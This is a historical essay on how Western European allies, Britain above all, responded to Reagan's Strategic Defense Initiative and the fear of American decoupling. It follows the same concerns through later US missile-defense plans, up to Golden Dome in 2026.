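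Soviet records show that the Americans were right about the breadth of the work. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig (2017) reconstructs the program from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a defense industry adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large groups of projects, D-20 and SK-1000. D-20 covered ground-based defenses, including A-135, the new system for Moscow, and a planned successor to protect the country's main administrative centers. SK-1000 covered space-based missile defense and anti-satellite weapons.

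But the leadership did not commit to deploying any of this. It wanted the technical base for a layered defense by 1995 in case one became necessary. Most of the projects were older than the decision, and the defense industry used SDI to get money for them. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had already concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

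One of the most ambitious space projects was Skif, an orbiting laser for use against satellites. Engineers had been working on it since 1976, but by 1984 they still had no laser suitable for space. The 1985 decision required them to fly a mock-up quickly. Before the launch in May 1987, officials canceled the experiments that resembled weapon tests because these would have undercut Soviet arms-control diplomacy. A software error then kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, and by September all work on its successor had stopped.

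The Moscow system, A-135, did better. It entered experimental service in December 1989, and the Soviet Union and then Russia installed its interceptors between 1990 and 1992. Heseltine's warning about the mid-1990s was therefore reasonable, at least about the timing. Podvig also reports that the agreement to scrap intermediate-range missiles removed a key part of these defenses' mission. Soviet planners had therefore been preparing to stop some of the weapons that NATO had deployed to strengthen the coupling between America and Europe.

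After the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Soviet planners concentrated more on getting past American missile defenses than on copying them. They studied missiles that finished their powered ascent sooner, new decoys and maneuvering warheads. One design gave the heavy SS-18 eight separate second stages, so that the defenders would face more targets early in the flight. Most of these measures used proven technology and were relatively cheap. The Soviet Union held them in reserve in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty, and put none of them into effect.

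Thatcher was thus only partly right to predict that the other side would surely follow. The Soviet Union followed the United States into research, but came to prefer cheaper countermeasures to a shield of its own. The argument from symmetry is therefore less persuasive than it was in 1985, but Soviet leaders were reacting to a research program, and a working American shield might have changed their minds. British officials also became less worried. According to Stocker, they had concluded by the end of the 1980s that SDI technology was not promising enough to undermine nuclear deterrence for the foreseeable future.

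### Moscow's appeal to the allies

Soviet engineers worked on defenses while their government told West Europeans that American ones would endanger them. Uchrinscko examined Soviet public statements and press from March 1983 to November 1985. One commentator warned that even a small reduction in the damage to American territory might tempt Washington into "'limited' wars far from America's shores, first of all in Europe". Another calculated that missiles would take 8 to 10 minutes to reach Europe and 15 to 20 to reach the United States, so Europe would get only "a semblance of defense". When US Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger gave the allies 60 days to say whether they would join the research, a Soviet writer asked who would want to acknowledge being Washington's "vassal".

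Europeans had raised the main objections during the Sentinel dispute, so the campaign can hardly have created their opposition. Uchrinscko describes it as an attempt to exploit existing doubts. He relied on public statements, so he could not measure how many people they persuaded. Podvig's documents suggest that some apparent moves against SDI had other origins. In August 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty banning weapons in space and suspended its anti-satellite tests. Podvig traces both steps to earlier Soviet efforts and to scientists who wanted such a ban. He says Soviet leaders had not yet grasped the scale of Reagan's program.

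Soviet hostility to SDI gives some reason to doubt that the program would decouple America from Western Europe. Uchrinscko says that separating the two politically was a major objective of Soviet strategy. If Soviet leaders had expected an American missile shield to cause this separation, they would have had some reason to let Reagan build it. Instead they tried to stop him, and their first complaint was that he wanted to take away their ability to retaliate against an American first strike. They may have expected decoupling but thought that the danger to the Soviet Union outweighed any gain in Europe.

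## How allied governments responded, 1983 to 1987

Allied governments had to take a position on SDI long before anyone could settle these arguments. Breyman's *SDI, The Federal Republic of Germany, and NATO* describes the first European reactions as a mix of disbelief and irritation. Over the next three years, several governments came to support the research but set conditions for anything beyond it. Britain's path to this position is the easiest to trace because its government has since declassified many of the papers.

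### Doubts in London

In July 1984 Percy Cradock, Thatcher's foreign affairs adviser, described SDI as "highly speculative", "horrendously expensive" and highly destabilizing. Wyn Rees and Azriel Bermant quote his note in *Nuclear Divergence between Britain and the United States*. In October Michael Heseltine, the defense secretary, and Geoffrey Howe, the foreign secretary, jointly warned Thatcher about the ABM Treaty and a new arms race. Their 77-page minute, *Ballistic Missile Defence*, recommended a skeptical stance toward the American program. They thought that countermeasures might get British missiles past any new Soviet defenses, but that the subject could start to affect Britain's public debate over Trident.

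According to The Space Review, Thatcher supported SDI long before Washington offered any research money, often over objections from others in her government. However, she supported only the research. She doubted that a shield would work, and she was appalled that an American president was questioning nuclear deterrence. John Weston, who headed the Foreign Office's defense department, advised her that research could not turn into development without testing, which the ABM Treaty restricted. She could therefore back the research, hold the Americans to the treaty, and leave the question of a shield for later. Opposing SDI outright would not have stopped it, and would have annoyed the United States, which was selling Britain its Trident missiles.

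### Camp David, December 1984

Thatcher met Reagan at Camp David on 22 December 1984, less than a week after her first meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev, then a rising member of the Politburo. Gorbachev had asked her to tell her friend the president not to go ahead with space weapons. He had also warned that the Soviet Union would answer SDI with its own shield or, more probably, with better offensive weapons.

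In the American record of the conversation, published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation as *Thatcher-Reagan meeting at Camp David* (1984), Thatcher backed the research but then raised several objections. She said that nuclear weapons had given Europe forty years of peace, and that abolishing them would make conventional, chemical or biological war more likely. She also argued that scientists had always found a way around new weapons, and that even if a shield was 95 percent successful, over 60 million people would still die from the weapons that got through.

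She did not say whose deaths she meant. If she meant Americans, 60 million was about a quarter of the population, so a shield that stopped 95 percent of the warheads would have prevented a much smaller share of the deaths. If a full attack would otherwise have killed 200 million, the shield would have prevented 70 percent of them. In the model of the patron's decision, a reduction of that size led Cheysson's America to stay out of the war. Frost's America also stayed out, though a slightly larger reduction would have led it to fight.

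The figure of 60 million does not appear in the British record, the National Security Archive's *Record of a Meeting Between the Prime Minister and President Reagan*, which has much more about treaties and crises. In that record, Thatcher called the ABM Treaty a keystone of deterrence and arms control, and said that deploying weapons in space would mean renegotiating both it and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. If Moscow thought the Americans were acquiring a shield, she said, it would insist on many more offensive missiles, and arms control would fail. She argued that a partial shield would be destabilizing, and that the transition from deterrence to defense would be particularly risky because each side would be tempted to destroy the other's defenses before they were finished. She added that any such system would have to fire automatically, making a crisis even harder to manage.

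Before Thatcher raised these objections, Reagan had told her privately that he wanted weapons that destroyed weapons rather than people, that he did not seek a one-sided advantage, and that he would put a successful system at the service of all countries. In the larger meeting that followed, within two hours of Reagan's remarks, Shultz made a more modest case for using defenses to protect American nuclear weapons, not to make them unnecessary as Reagan had proposed. He accepted that some Soviet missiles might get through, but said that Soviet planners would not know how many, or how much the United States would have left to retaliate with. McFarlane, by then national security adviser, added that partial defenses might cost the Americans less to build than they would cost the Soviets to overwhelm. Thatcher replied that this sounded like a bid for superiority.

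Neither record shows Thatcher asking whether a protected America would still fight for Europe. She came closest when she expressed her fear of conventional war. When Shultz volunteered that any system would defend the allies too, she asked whether it would work against cruise missiles, and McFarlane said it would. She may have thought it tactless to question the president's word to his face, and she had just told Gorbachev that he would never divide Europe from America. Still, she was otherwise very frank in the conversation, and she spent her time on deterrence, arms control and the treaty.

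Thatcher (1993), in *The Downing Street Years*, recalls jotting down four points while she talked to McFarlane, after which her officials filled in the details. Reagan accepted the text over lunch, and she read it to the press:

1. The American and Western aim was to maintain balance, taking account of Soviet developments, and not to achieve superiority.
2. In view of treaty obligations, any deployment related to SDI would have to be a matter for negotiation.
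3. The overall aim was to enhance deterrence and not to undercut it.
4. East-West negotiations should aim for security with fewer offensive weapons on both sides.

Howe thought that the four points went a long way toward drawing SDI's "most disturbing teeth". Shultz thought that Reagan had conceded too much. Both may have overrated the second point. It obliged Washington to negotiate with Moscow before deploying a shield, but not to reach an agreement, and either side could leave the ABM Treaty on six months' notice. The four points also did not cover the protection of Europe or the American guarantee. But any allied government could quote them whenever an American official went further than the president had.

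Thatcher handled the subject herself for a while. She had asked for a technical briefing, and McFarlane offered to give it himself in London. Citing newly opened files, Owen (2016) reports in *Thatcher kept FCO officials in the dark over Reagan security briefing* that Thatcher's office did not tell senior Foreign Office officials about the planned briefing.

### Howe's speech

On 15 March 1985, three days after American and Soviet negotiators opened new arms talks in Geneva, Howe made some of the ministers' private doubts public in a speech at RUSI. He warned that SDI could destabilize relations between the superpowers, and that there was no advantage in "a new Maginot Line of the 21st century" if cheaper countermeasures could get around it. Cheysson had used the same image the year before out of concern for the allies left undefended in front of the line, whereas Howe objected that the line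 would not hold.

Howe's speech went little beyond what Thatcher had told Reagan in December, but its public effect was very different. The Times warned of one of the most serious rifts in the alliance's history, at a moment when Moscow was hoping to decouple Europe from America. In its view, then, Europe's criticism of the shield might drive the two apart. Richard Perle, visiting London, made Washington's anger clear. According to Rees and Bermant, Thatcher agreed with much of the speech but found it too blunt. The historian Richard Aldous thinks she let Howe take the blame.

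### The invitation to join the research

Later that month Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, invited the allies to take part in SDI research and gave them 60 days to answer. Peace Magazine, a Canadian campaigning publication, called the deadline "absurd" and complained that American officials were telling allies to join or fall behind in technology. Many European governments disliked the deadline too, but the invitation let them argue about contracts, patents and trade secrets, on which a compromise was possible, and put off the question of whether the alliance should ever have a missile shield.

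Heseltine disliked the Americans' tactics that March. They wanted NATO to condemn the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk as a breach of the ABM Treaty, though his own experts said the evidence was inconclusive. In a minute titled *Strategic Defence Initiative*, he told Thatcher he suspected that Washington was building a public record of Soviet violations to prepare the alliance for an American shield. He may have been right about the motive, but the radar did violate the treaty, as the Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989.

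Heseltine first wanted the Europeans to answer the invitation together. Charles Powell, Thatcher's private secretary for foreign affairs, told her in *Powell note to MT* that Heseltine wanted to "build up a body of opinion sceptical of SDI". Instead Britain negotiated for itself. Heseltine asked for 5 percent, apparently of the research spending, or $1.3 billion of a program then estimated at $26 billion. According to the archive's summary of Heseltine's minute *British Participation in SDI Research*, Powell wondered whether this was a "wrecking bid", a demand so large that Washington would have to refuse. But in the later minute *UK Participation in Strategic Defence Initiative Research*, Heseltine feared that officials were undoing his agreement with Weinberger, which suggests that by then he wanted the deal.

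Britain signed its SDI research agreement on 6 December 1985 without a guaranteed share of the work. Three days later Heseltine (1985), in *1985 Statement on the Strategic Defence Initiative*, assured the House of Commons that policy remained firmly based on the four points. Britain had agreed to sell research to the Americans, but it remained free to oppose whatever they built with the results. The Heritage Foundation's *Western Europe Warms to SDI* (1986) therefore overstated the agreement's significance in counting it as a sign that European skepticism was "giving way inexorably to support".

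West Germany needed more time because its coalition was divided. Chancellor Helmut Kohl, a Christian Democrat, endorsed the research in the spring of 1985 and wanted to stay close to Washington. His foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the leading Free Democrat, worried about détente and arms control and preferred to cooperate on technology with France. Wörner, the defense minister, was turning toward his own plan for a European missile defense. Kohl told parliament that SDI must not decouple Europe from the United States or create zones of different security within the alliance. He had made the fear of decoupling into a government condition, which went further than any of the four points.

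The West German coalition compromised by treating participation in SDI as a matter for industry. The economics minister, Martin Bangemann, a Free Democrat like Genscher, signed an agreement with Weinberger in March 1986. It set rules for companies competing for contracts, and Bonn contributed no public money. This allowed Kohl to show Washington that he had joined and Genscher to say that West Germany had not endorsed a missile shield.

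In Luc-André Brunet's *NATO and the Strategic Defence Initiative*, a 2022 collection of studies from newly available archives, Andreas Lutsch classes Bonn's policy as "anchoring" American extended nuclear deterrence. On this view, Kohl joined SDI at least partly because he feared the US guarantee would weaken. An ally that fears abandonment can try to stop its patron's plans or make itself useful and hope to influence them, and Kohl had little hope of stopping Reagan.

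Italy followed with an agreement in September 1986. In the same volume, Marilena Gala examines whether the Italians saw SDI as a technological breakthrough for the whole alliance. Italy had less at stake in the strategic dispute than West Germany, because the armies that would have fought over West Germany were far from Italy. Italian companies also wanted the work.

### The governments that declined

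President François Mitterrand refused to commit France to the program in May 1985. French leaders did not want their scientists and companies to become subcontractors in a program that Americans controlled, or to endorse a challenge to nuclear deterrence. But they also feared that Europe would fall behind in computing, lasers and new materials if billions of dollars went to American laboratories. France had therefore proposed EUREKA, a European program for advanced civilian technology, in April, and 17 European countries launched it in Paris in July.

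EUREKA had no large central budget. Companies and research institutes from at least two member countries proposed a joint project aimed at something they could sell, and each government decided whether to help pay for its own participants. Britain, West Germany and Italy also joined, so governments did not have to choose between EUREKA and SDI. French companies could still bid for SDI contracts. Ilaria Parisi's chapter in Brunet's volume describes the French response as turning a strategic threat into a technological opportunity. EUREKA did not address the strategic threat, because better industrial technology had no bearing on whether an American president would defend West Germany. It addressed a different fear, that SDI would make the United States richer and more advanced than its allies even if no shield ever worked.

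Fear of decoupling can have had little to do with Canada's refusal. Canada shares a continent with the United States and lies under the flight path of Soviet missiles, so it did not have to wonder whether an attack on it would concern the Americans. Prime Minister Brian Mulroney announced on 7 September 1985 that his government would stay out, as the American embassy reported the same day in the Reagan Library's *Prime Minister Mulroney Announces GOC Decision on Strategic Defense Initiative*. Canadian companies could still take part. Galarneau notes that Australia, another ally far from the German front, had also refused.

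Mulroney's reasons for declining were mostly domestic. According to Oxford University Press Canada, he was seeking a free trade agreement with the United States and did not want to be seen cooperating with the unpopular Reagan administration on a prominent military project at the same time. In a May 1985 assessment reprinted in Granatstein (2020), the CIA observed that a fairly small opposition had confused Canada's whole defense debate by bringing SDI into it. Brunet, who wrote the chapter on Canada, calls the decision a "polite no" and asks how far it was a question of sovereignty.

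The governments of the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway also stayed out. The Dutch were not hostile to the research itself, and Ruud van Dijk's chapter on them is titled "We Have to Do the Research". The Danish government had less freedom than most because a parliamentary majority opposed much of NATO's nuclear policy and repeatedly made ministers record reservations in alliance statements. Jakob Linnet Schmidt's chapter, *Danish and Norwegian Responses to SDI* (2022), places the two countries between "low-voiced scepticism and outspoken opposition".

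Governments such as those of Norway and the Netherlands took little risk by refusing to sign a research agreement, because NATO would defend their countries either way. Kohl would have found it harder to refuse, because West Germany hosted a large American army and the U.S. Congress regularly complained about its cost.

### Washington's assurances

Hiebert notes that American officials began to adjust their public position on SDI to accommodate European concerns. They spoke less about replacing deterrence and more about strengthening it, and they promised to consult their allies. But some of Reagan's assurances increased allied concerns. When he told Thatcher that he would make a successful system available to every country, she was horrified that he might give away a hard-won lead in technology.

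Paul Nitze, Shultz's adviser on arms control, gave a more substantial answer in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. He set conditions that a missile defense would have to meet before the United States deployed it, and the administration soon adopted them as policy. The system had to work, survive an attack on itself, and be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defense had to be cheaper than adding the missiles needed to beat it. Otherwise the Soviet Union could always defeat the system by building more missiles.

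The last condition was very demanding. If one more Soviet warhead cost $5 million and stopping it cost $4 million, the defense would meet the condition. But if the Soviet Union spent another $1 million on nine decoys that looked exactly like the warhead, the defenders would have to pay for ten interceptions instead of one. They would then spend $40 million to counter $6 million of Soviet spending, and the defense would no longer meet the condition.

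Nitze's criteria answered several of the objections Thatcher had raised at Camp David. A shield that could survive an attack would give Moscow less reason to strike it first, and one that was cheap to enlarge would give Moscow less reason to build more missiles. But the criteria should not have comforted anyone who feared decoupling, because they allowed only shields that might make the United States safe and ruled out poor ones that would have left American cities about as exposed as before. They still had a practical appeal for worried allies, since no shield seemed likely to meet them for many years.

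Other American statements undid some of this reassurance. In February 1985 Thatcher told reporters in Washington that many years would pass between research and deployment, but General Abrahamson then said that he had moved space tests of missile tracking and targeting systems forward to 1987. Howe's office warned Downing Street that some officials were arguing for field tests in the gray areas of the ABM Treaty, which could undo its central provisions sooner than anyone expected.

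In October the administration announced its broader reading of the ABM Treaty, which Kohl considered a major political blunder. Shultz thought the new reading was legally sound but worried about the allies. He promised to consult them closely, and to negotiate with Moscow before any deployment. The administration said it would keep the research within the old, narrow reading for the time being. Rees and Bermant give the British government, along with Congress, some of the credit for holding the administration to that reading.

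In Britain, the dispute extended to the missile early-warning radar station at Fylingdales in Yorkshire, which the Americans wanted to modernize. Heseltine told Weinberger that this would be politically damaging, since the Labour opposition was saying that the radar and SDI served American interests rather than British ones. The British government asked the United States to design SDI without Fylingdales, and the Americans agreed. The British worry here was closer to entrapment than to abandonment, because the station gave the Soviet Union a reason to attack Yorkshire but did nothing to protect Britain from missiles.

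In February 1986 Thatcher wrote to Reagan proposing a bargain in which the superpowers would strengthen the ABM Treaty and reduce their offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to carry out particular defensive programs before a fixed date. She urged him to reassure Moscow that no American shield would suddenly appear. Reagan's staff found the letter "disturbing", partly because Nitze had been making nearly the same proposal inside the administration without success. They admitted that her position was understandable for Britain, but they thought she wanted to keep SDI mainly as leverage for arms reductions and a hedge against Soviet defenses, while the president wanted an actual shield. This was a fair description of a difference that the four points had obscured.

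### Reykjavik

Reagan met Gorbachev, by then the Soviet leader, at Reykjavik in Iceland on 11 and 12 October 1986, and they went much further towards disarmament than their advisers had expected. The Americans proposed abolishing all offensive ballistic missiles within ten years. Gorbachev wanted to abolish all strategic weapons, and Reagan said he would be willing to give up nuclear weapons altogether. They reached no deal because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

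Many allied leaders were less upset that the Reykjavik summit had failed than that Reagan and Gorbachev had come so close to a deal. Reagan had been ready to bargain away the weapons on which NATO's strategy depended, without consulting the allies that relied on them. Thatcher had an additional problem because she was buying Trident ballistic missiles from the United States, which could hardly have kept supplying them after abolishing its own.

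At Reykjavik, Reagan nearly agreed to abolish ballistic missiles. Abolition would have had much the same effect on the American guarantee to Europe as giving both superpowers perfect shields against the missiles, which was the outcome allies had most reason to fear. Europeans had spent three years worrying that technology might one day produce it.

Reagan was dismissive of the ABM Treaty when Thatcher spoke to him by phone afterward. He called it extraordinary that two governments had promised to deprive their people of the right to defend themselves. She flew to Camp David again in November and obtained more assurances. NATO would continue to rely on "effective nuclear deterrents based upon a mix of systems", the United States would keep helping to modernize Britain's nuclear force, and SDI research would stay within the treaty. Rees and Bermant describe the last promise as designed to reassure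 Europe and prevent decoupling.

Thatcher came to see SDI as a blessing, because Reagan's determination to keep it had stopped him from agreeing to give up nuclear weapons. The dispute soon lost its urgency as the superpowers turned to the intermediate-range missiles in Europe and a Democratic-controlled Congress cut SDI's budget.

### How much decoupling mattered

Breyman lists decoupling first among European strategic concerns, ahead of instability and the arms race, the ABM Treaty, the British and French nuclear forces, and cost, but the list does not show which concern influenced governments. Andreoni's doctoral thesis, *Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative and transatlantic relations, 1983-86*, uses primary sources to compare Britain, France and West Germany, and concludes that European leaders found SDI's anti-nuclear ambitions its most disruptive feature. The British papers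 fit this conclusion well. In February 1986 Howe's private secretary passed on the foreign secretary's "strong conviction" that Britain must not give the impression of regarding a nuclear-free world as realistic or desirable.

The two fears overlap somewhat, because an America that renounced nuclear weapons could not use them to defend Europe. If Reagan had presented SDI from the beginning as a way of protecting missile silos, he would have removed most of the fear that America would give up its nuclear weapons. But someone worried about decoupling would still have watched to see whether the defense spread to the cities.

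Rees and Bermant list five matters on which London and Washington differed: shared vulnerability, deterrence, arms control, the program's credibility, and the effect on Britain's own missiles. They also report the fear that Britain would be effectively defenseless if Soviet defenses neutralized the British force and the United States then decoupled itself from NATO. So some in London did fear decoupling, but ministers spent most of their effort on the treaty.

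Britain's support for the ABM Treaty may have been a discreet way to prevent decoupling. As long as the treaty held, the United States could not defend its cities against missiles, and British ministers did not have to tell Americans that they preferred those cities to stay at risk. This would help explain why Thatcher did not mention decoupling at Camp David. It explains the internal papers less convincingly, because officials had no such reason to be polite there and still wrote mostly about arms races, arms control and Trident.

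A government's decision to join or refuse SDI does not settle whether it feared decoupling. West Germany, which depended most on the American guarantee, signed, while Canada, which had the least reason to fear decoupling, declined. That would be evidence against the fear if frightened allies always resisted, but Kohl's case suggests that they may also comply. The governments' requests in return are better evidence. Kohl asked for equal security within the alliance, which is a demand about decoupling. Britain asked for limits on testing, negotiations with Moscow and a share of the contracts, and Mitterrand set up a technology program.

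Public opinion limited what governments could do, though usually not through campaigns specifically against SDI. The peace movements had already peaked when Reagan gave his speech and were busy with the new intermediate-range missiles. *British and international peace campaigning against the strategic defence initiative*, Patrick Burke's chapter in Brunet's volume, finds that most of them opposed SDI without making it a priority, and that the British movement barely discussed it for a long time. Governments were more worried that SDI would weaken the case they had just made to their voters. They had justified accepting American missiles by arguing that nuclear deterrence kept the peace, and Reagan was now calling for something better than deterrence.

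Cost mattered less for the decision to join, because the participants hoped to receive American money rather than spend their own. It would have mattered a great deal if anyone had asked them to help pay for a shield, but no government faced that question before the INF Treaty of December 1987. By then relations had improved both within NATO and between East and West. Ball points out that theories of alliances predict the opposite, that allies drift apart when the enemy looks less threatening.

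## What later missile defenses show

The United States never built SDI's shield, so nobody could observe how it would have affected the American guarantee. Later history doesn't provide a direct test either, because a large Russian attack could still destroy the United States in 2026, and Europeans have never had a protector that was safe from Moscow. But American governments have planned several smaller shields since the Cold War. Some left the allies out and others included them, which gives some idea of what the allies objected to. In 2026 the United States also began to withdraw forces from Europe, even though it had no shield against Russia.

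### The plans of 1999 to 2002

By the late 1990s, American missile defense planning focused less on Russia than on North Korea, Iran and Iraq. In August 1998 North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The next year Congress made national missile defense official policy. President Clinton's plan, which started with 100 interceptors in Alaska, was meant to protect the fifty states against a few warheads and did not cover Europe.

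Europeans revived the complaint of the 1980s almost at once. Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister, warned in November 1999 that the plan would create different standards of security within NATO, the outcome that Kohl had ruled out for SDI. As with Sentinel, the charge of decoupling did not really fit the system, because a hundred interceptors could not have stopped a serious Russian attack and Americans would still have shared that danger with Europe.

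Thatcher had come to support missile defense by then. At Camp David in 1984 she had told Reagan that nuclear weapons kept the peace, but in 1998 she argued in public that deterrence alone was no longer enough and that the West needed defenses against the missiles of hostile smaller states. A limited defense against a different enemy, such as North Korea, did not threaten Britain's Trident missiles or NATO's strategy, so she could support it without changing her mind about the Soviet Union.

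President George W. Bush took office in January 2001 and soon extended the planned protection to the allies. Wyn Bowen, a lecturer at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College, surveyed European reactions that July. According to *Europe and Missile Defense*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, the extension eased concerns about a "Fortress America", but Europeans still worried about Russia and China. If Russia built more offensive weapons in response, Britain and France might have to make costly additions to their own forces. Bringing Russia under the shield or sharing the technology with it would not have helped them, because Russian defenses could then have stopped British and French missiles. Europeans also doubted that North Korea or Iran would ever fire a missile at them, and did not want to help pay for a system that might cost more than $50 billion by 2015.

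The change from Clinton's plan to Bush's is the nearest this history comes to an experiment. The enemies stayed the same, the planned coverage grew to include the allies, and their fear of Fortress America eased. The comparison is rough, because Bush had also begun to consult the allies and was plainly determined to go ahead, which made opposition less useful. But if the wider coverage did calm them, they were probably worried more about the unfairness of America protecting only itself than about a loss of American self-interest in defending them, which a shield over Europe could not restore.

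### After the ABM Treaty

According to Bowen, Europe's one seemingly nonnegotiable demand in 2001 was that Washington agree with Russia on changing the ABM Treaty, or at least try seriously to do so before leaving it. Bush talked to President Vladimir Putin but got no agreement. He announced the American withdrawal in December 2001, and it took effect the following June.

Allied governments objected surprisingly little to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The attacks of 11 September had recently led NATO to invoke its mutual-defense clause for the first time, on America's behalf. Putin also made the withdrawal easier to accept. He called it a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, and in May 2002 he signed a treaty with Bush to reduce strategic warheads. Europeans had worried most about Moscow's reaction, so his restraint removed their main objection, at least for some years.

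Several allies then helped with missile defense. In 2003 Britain let the United States upgrade the radar at Fylingdales, although the Thatcher government had asked the Americans to design SDI without it. Denmark agreed to a similar upgrade at Thule in Greenland a year later, and Japan decided to buy American interceptors. Canada declined to take part in 2005, as it had declined SDI. In 2004 seven more countries joined NATO, largely because they wanted American protection from Russia. They evidently thought that protection was still worth having after the treaty ended.

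European allies had little reason to fear decoupling after 2002, since the United States was still exposed to Russian missiles. It eventually installed 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Even if each one destroyed a warhead, they would stop less than 3 percent of the 1,550 that a later treaty allowed Russia to deploy. The allies' calm therefore shows that they can accept a light shield against missiles from countries other than Russia, but not how they would have reacted to a heavy shield against Russian ones.

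The worry about Russia outlasted the worry about Fortress America. In 2018 Putin presented new arms, including a hypersonic glide weapon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, though he may have wanted some of them anyway.

### NATO's own system

In 2007 the Bush administration proposed putting ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop long-range missiles from Iran. The interceptors would have covered the United States and most of Europe, but not some allies in the southeast, which were too close to Iran for that type of interceptor to protect. At the Bucharest summit in April 2008, NATO's leaders asked for ways to cover these countries too. Johan Holst had predicted in the 1960s that there would be a dispute over which parts of Europe to defend, and this was a mild version of it.

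Poland's government wanted American interceptors because they would bring American soldiers and equipment to Polish soil. It was afraid of Russia, and not much afraid of Iran, and it asked for a battery of Patriot missiles as part of the bargain. Poland and the United States signed their agreement in August 2008, within days of Russia's invasion of Georgia. When President Barack Obama canceled the project a year later, many Poles took this as a sign that the United States was backing away from them. The cancellation raised the same fear of decoupling that the prospect of an American missile shield had raised in Western Europe in 1983.

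Obama replaced the project with a radar in Turkey and shorter-range interceptors on ships and at land sites in Romania and, later, Poland. At the Lisbon summit in November 2010, NATO made defending all its European territory and population against ballistic missiles a task for the alliance. The United States supplies most of the equipment. In 2013 it dropped plans for a faster interceptor that would have helped protect American territory from European bases, so the system now mainly benefits Europe. NATO has always said that the system is not directed against Russia, and the system has too few interceptors to stop a large Russian attack.

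The fear of decoupling faded in these years partly because the defenses covered Europe, but probably more because the enemy was weaker. NATO did not need to threaten nuclear escalation to deter Iran, and a defense against Iran left both Europe and America open to Russian missiles, so the conditions for decoupling never arose. Coverage helps to explain why the allies were calmer in 2001 than in 2000. Poland was attracted mainly by the American presence.

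In the 1980s Europeans mostly treated missile defense as a threat to the American guarantee, but some now want it in case that guarantee fails. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made defenses against Russian missiles urgent. That year Germany launched the European Sky Shield Initiative, in which European countries pool resources for air and missile defense. In July 2026 European governments started an anti-missile project with Ukraine. Cao (2026), in *Is Europe’s anti-missile move with Ukraine ‘insurance’ against unpredictable US?*, reports analysts' view that Europe is "quietly planning for the day it might have to stand on its own".

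### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump returned to the goal of defending against all adversaries on 27 January 2025, when he ordered the system he later named Golden Dome. The order, as the Atlantic Council quotes it, calls for defense against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", including attacks by "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". It also aims to guarantee that the United States could strike back after an attack. The order thus again combines SDI's two possible purposes, protecting the population and protecting the forces for retaliation.

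Trump demanded a design for defending the American homeland and ordered a separate review for the allies. The review was to cover how the United States could cooperate more with allies on missile defense, better protect their populations and American troops abroad, and deliver American systems to them faster. He did not promise to extend the new shield over allied countries.

The design combines interceptors and sensors on land, at sea and in space. The most ambitious part is a large network of satellites that would destroy long-range missiles shortly after launch. Satellites in low orbit cannot stay above a launch site, so most of them are out of range at any moment. Suppose an interceptor in orbit averages 5 kilometers a second and has 150 seconds to reach a rising missile. It can cover a circle 750 kilometers in radius, or about 1.8 million square kilometers. The Earth's surface is 510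 million square kilometers, so keeping one interceptor within reach of any given launch site takes about 290 of them, spread evenly. Stopping ten missiles launched together takes about 2,900. These figures are approximate, and a better choice of orbits would lower them, but the number of interceptors needed would still grow in proportion to the number of missiles launched together.

Such a network could help allies against long-range missiles, because an interceptor might hit a missile before anyone knew whether it was headed for Chicago or Berlin. An American president would decide whether to fire interceptors at it. Like SDI's space weapons, the network would be less useful against the shorter-range missiles that can reach Europe.

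The White House first said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion and be finished in 2029, according to *‘Golden Dome’ and the Illusory Promise of Invulnerability* (2025), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, now expects it to cost $185 billion over ten years. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) contrasts this with the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that does everything in Trump's order. That is more than three times as much per year. Guetlein says outsiders misunderstand the design, but the Pentagon has refused to brief the budget office on it.

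In September 2026, he himself described a much smaller system than the order did. The first stage, due in 2028, would connect and improve existing systems to stop a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. A second stage, to follow by 2035, would use directed-energy weapons and other technology that is not ready. Congress had appropriated roughly $22.9 billion by April, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Trump asked for $18 billion more, but Senate Majority Leader John Thune indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to provide it through the special budget bill Trump wanted. In August, Novelly (2026), in *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, had reported Guetlein's warning that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made its funding a priority.

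Progress on the space-based interceptors is hard to judge. In August Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed ground tests, the first of four milestones, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. But CNA's 30 November article *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* describes the Pentagon dropping five companies from parts of the competition because they had not done well enough at that milestone. SpaceX was dropped from the software competition but remained in the one for hardware.

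Even a finished system might not make Americans safe from a major power. Brookings' *An Iron Dome for America* points out that Russia or China could fool many kinds of defenses with countermeasures or build more nuclear weapons. Golden Dome will be a light shield until at least the second stage. In the earlier example of the patron's decision, a light shield was the kind an ally had most reason to dislike, since it could remove the small dangers of staying out of a war but not the large dangers of fighting one. Holst's more hopeful point, that even a light shield rules out blackmail with one or two warheads, also applies.

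### What the allies make of it

Horovitz and Süß, who wrote the SWP paper, think American missile defense will probably make progress even if Washington completes only a fraction of the plan. They find the risks and benefits for Germany and Europe hard to assess. They advise Europeans to avoid an open confrontation over the plan to keep as much freedom of action as possible. Thatcher handled SDI in a similar way.

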